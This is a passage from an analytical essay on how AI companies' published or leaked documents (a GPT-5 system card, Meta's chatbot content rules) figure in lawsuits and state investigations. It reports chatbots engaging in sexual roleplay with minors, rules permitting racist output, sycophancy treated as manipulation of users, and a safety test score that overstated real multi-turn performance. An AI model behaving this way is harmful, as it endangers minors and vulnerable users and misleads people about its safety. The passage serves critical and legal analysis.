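The complaint also cites evidence about testing from the system card for GPT-5, a report that OpenAI issued with the model in August 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The system card does not explain why GPT-4o failed, but it shows that OpenAI's earlier perfect score came from a test that was easier than ordinary use. This criticism is more precise than any the family's lawyers could draw from the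 Model Spec.

### Documents, publicity and legal power

Skeptics can argue that publicity and legal power change companies, and that the documents in these cases were only the occasion. ImageNet's labels were public for a decade before they caused a scandal, and they drew wide attention only when a website applied insulting ones to its visitors. Reporters brought Meta's rules to the attention of senators, who had the power to open an investigation.

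The leak of Meta's standards exposed rules on several subjects at once. Meta deleted the passages about romance with children. It had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it had no comment on the example about race and intelligence. Both subjects were in the same document and received the same publicity. Meta probably responded differently because sexualizing children is close to universally condemned and often illegal, while no law clearly forbids a chatbot from writing a racist paragraph on request. This supports the skeptics, since people with no power behind their complaint got nothing from an equally explicit document.

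The timing suggests that Meta's leaked rules helped officials contest its chatbots' behavior more than reports of the behavior alone did. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that the chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with minors, as LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* recounts. The rules leaked four months later, and the Senate investigation and the letter to 13 companies followed, both relying on the leak. Some officials had already been concerned. Senator Markey, who wrote to Meta after the leak, urged it "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots. But the leak let officials claim that Meta had approved the behavior in advance, which the April reports could not support.

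New Mexico's attorney general then obtained internal Meta messages that no one had published or leaked, through discovery, which requires each side in a lawsuit to hand over evidence. In January 2024, the head of Meta's child safety policy had objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18. That March, two employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said the messages also showed Zuckerberg asking to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide days before the trial was due to begin. Meta did not give the trial as the reason, but it is a likelier cause than the leak five months earlier.

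OpenAI has faced similar pressure. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states demanded its records on user engagement, minors and sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In October eight states filed separate lawsuits, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. The evidence includes the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states treat sycophancy, a fault in the model's values, as evidence that the company manipulated its users. They did not need a law against sycophancy because consumer protection law already forbids deceiving customers.

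Those lawsuits suggest how a published description could matter even to people with no right to a particular kind of chatbot. If the company in the dementia example had published a promise that its model gives weight to other people's safety, but had instructed its raters to ignore third parties, the daughter could report the promise as deceptive. A state attorney general could then demand the instructions. Her complaint would depend on the promise being specific and public, and on an official willing to sue over dangerous drivers.
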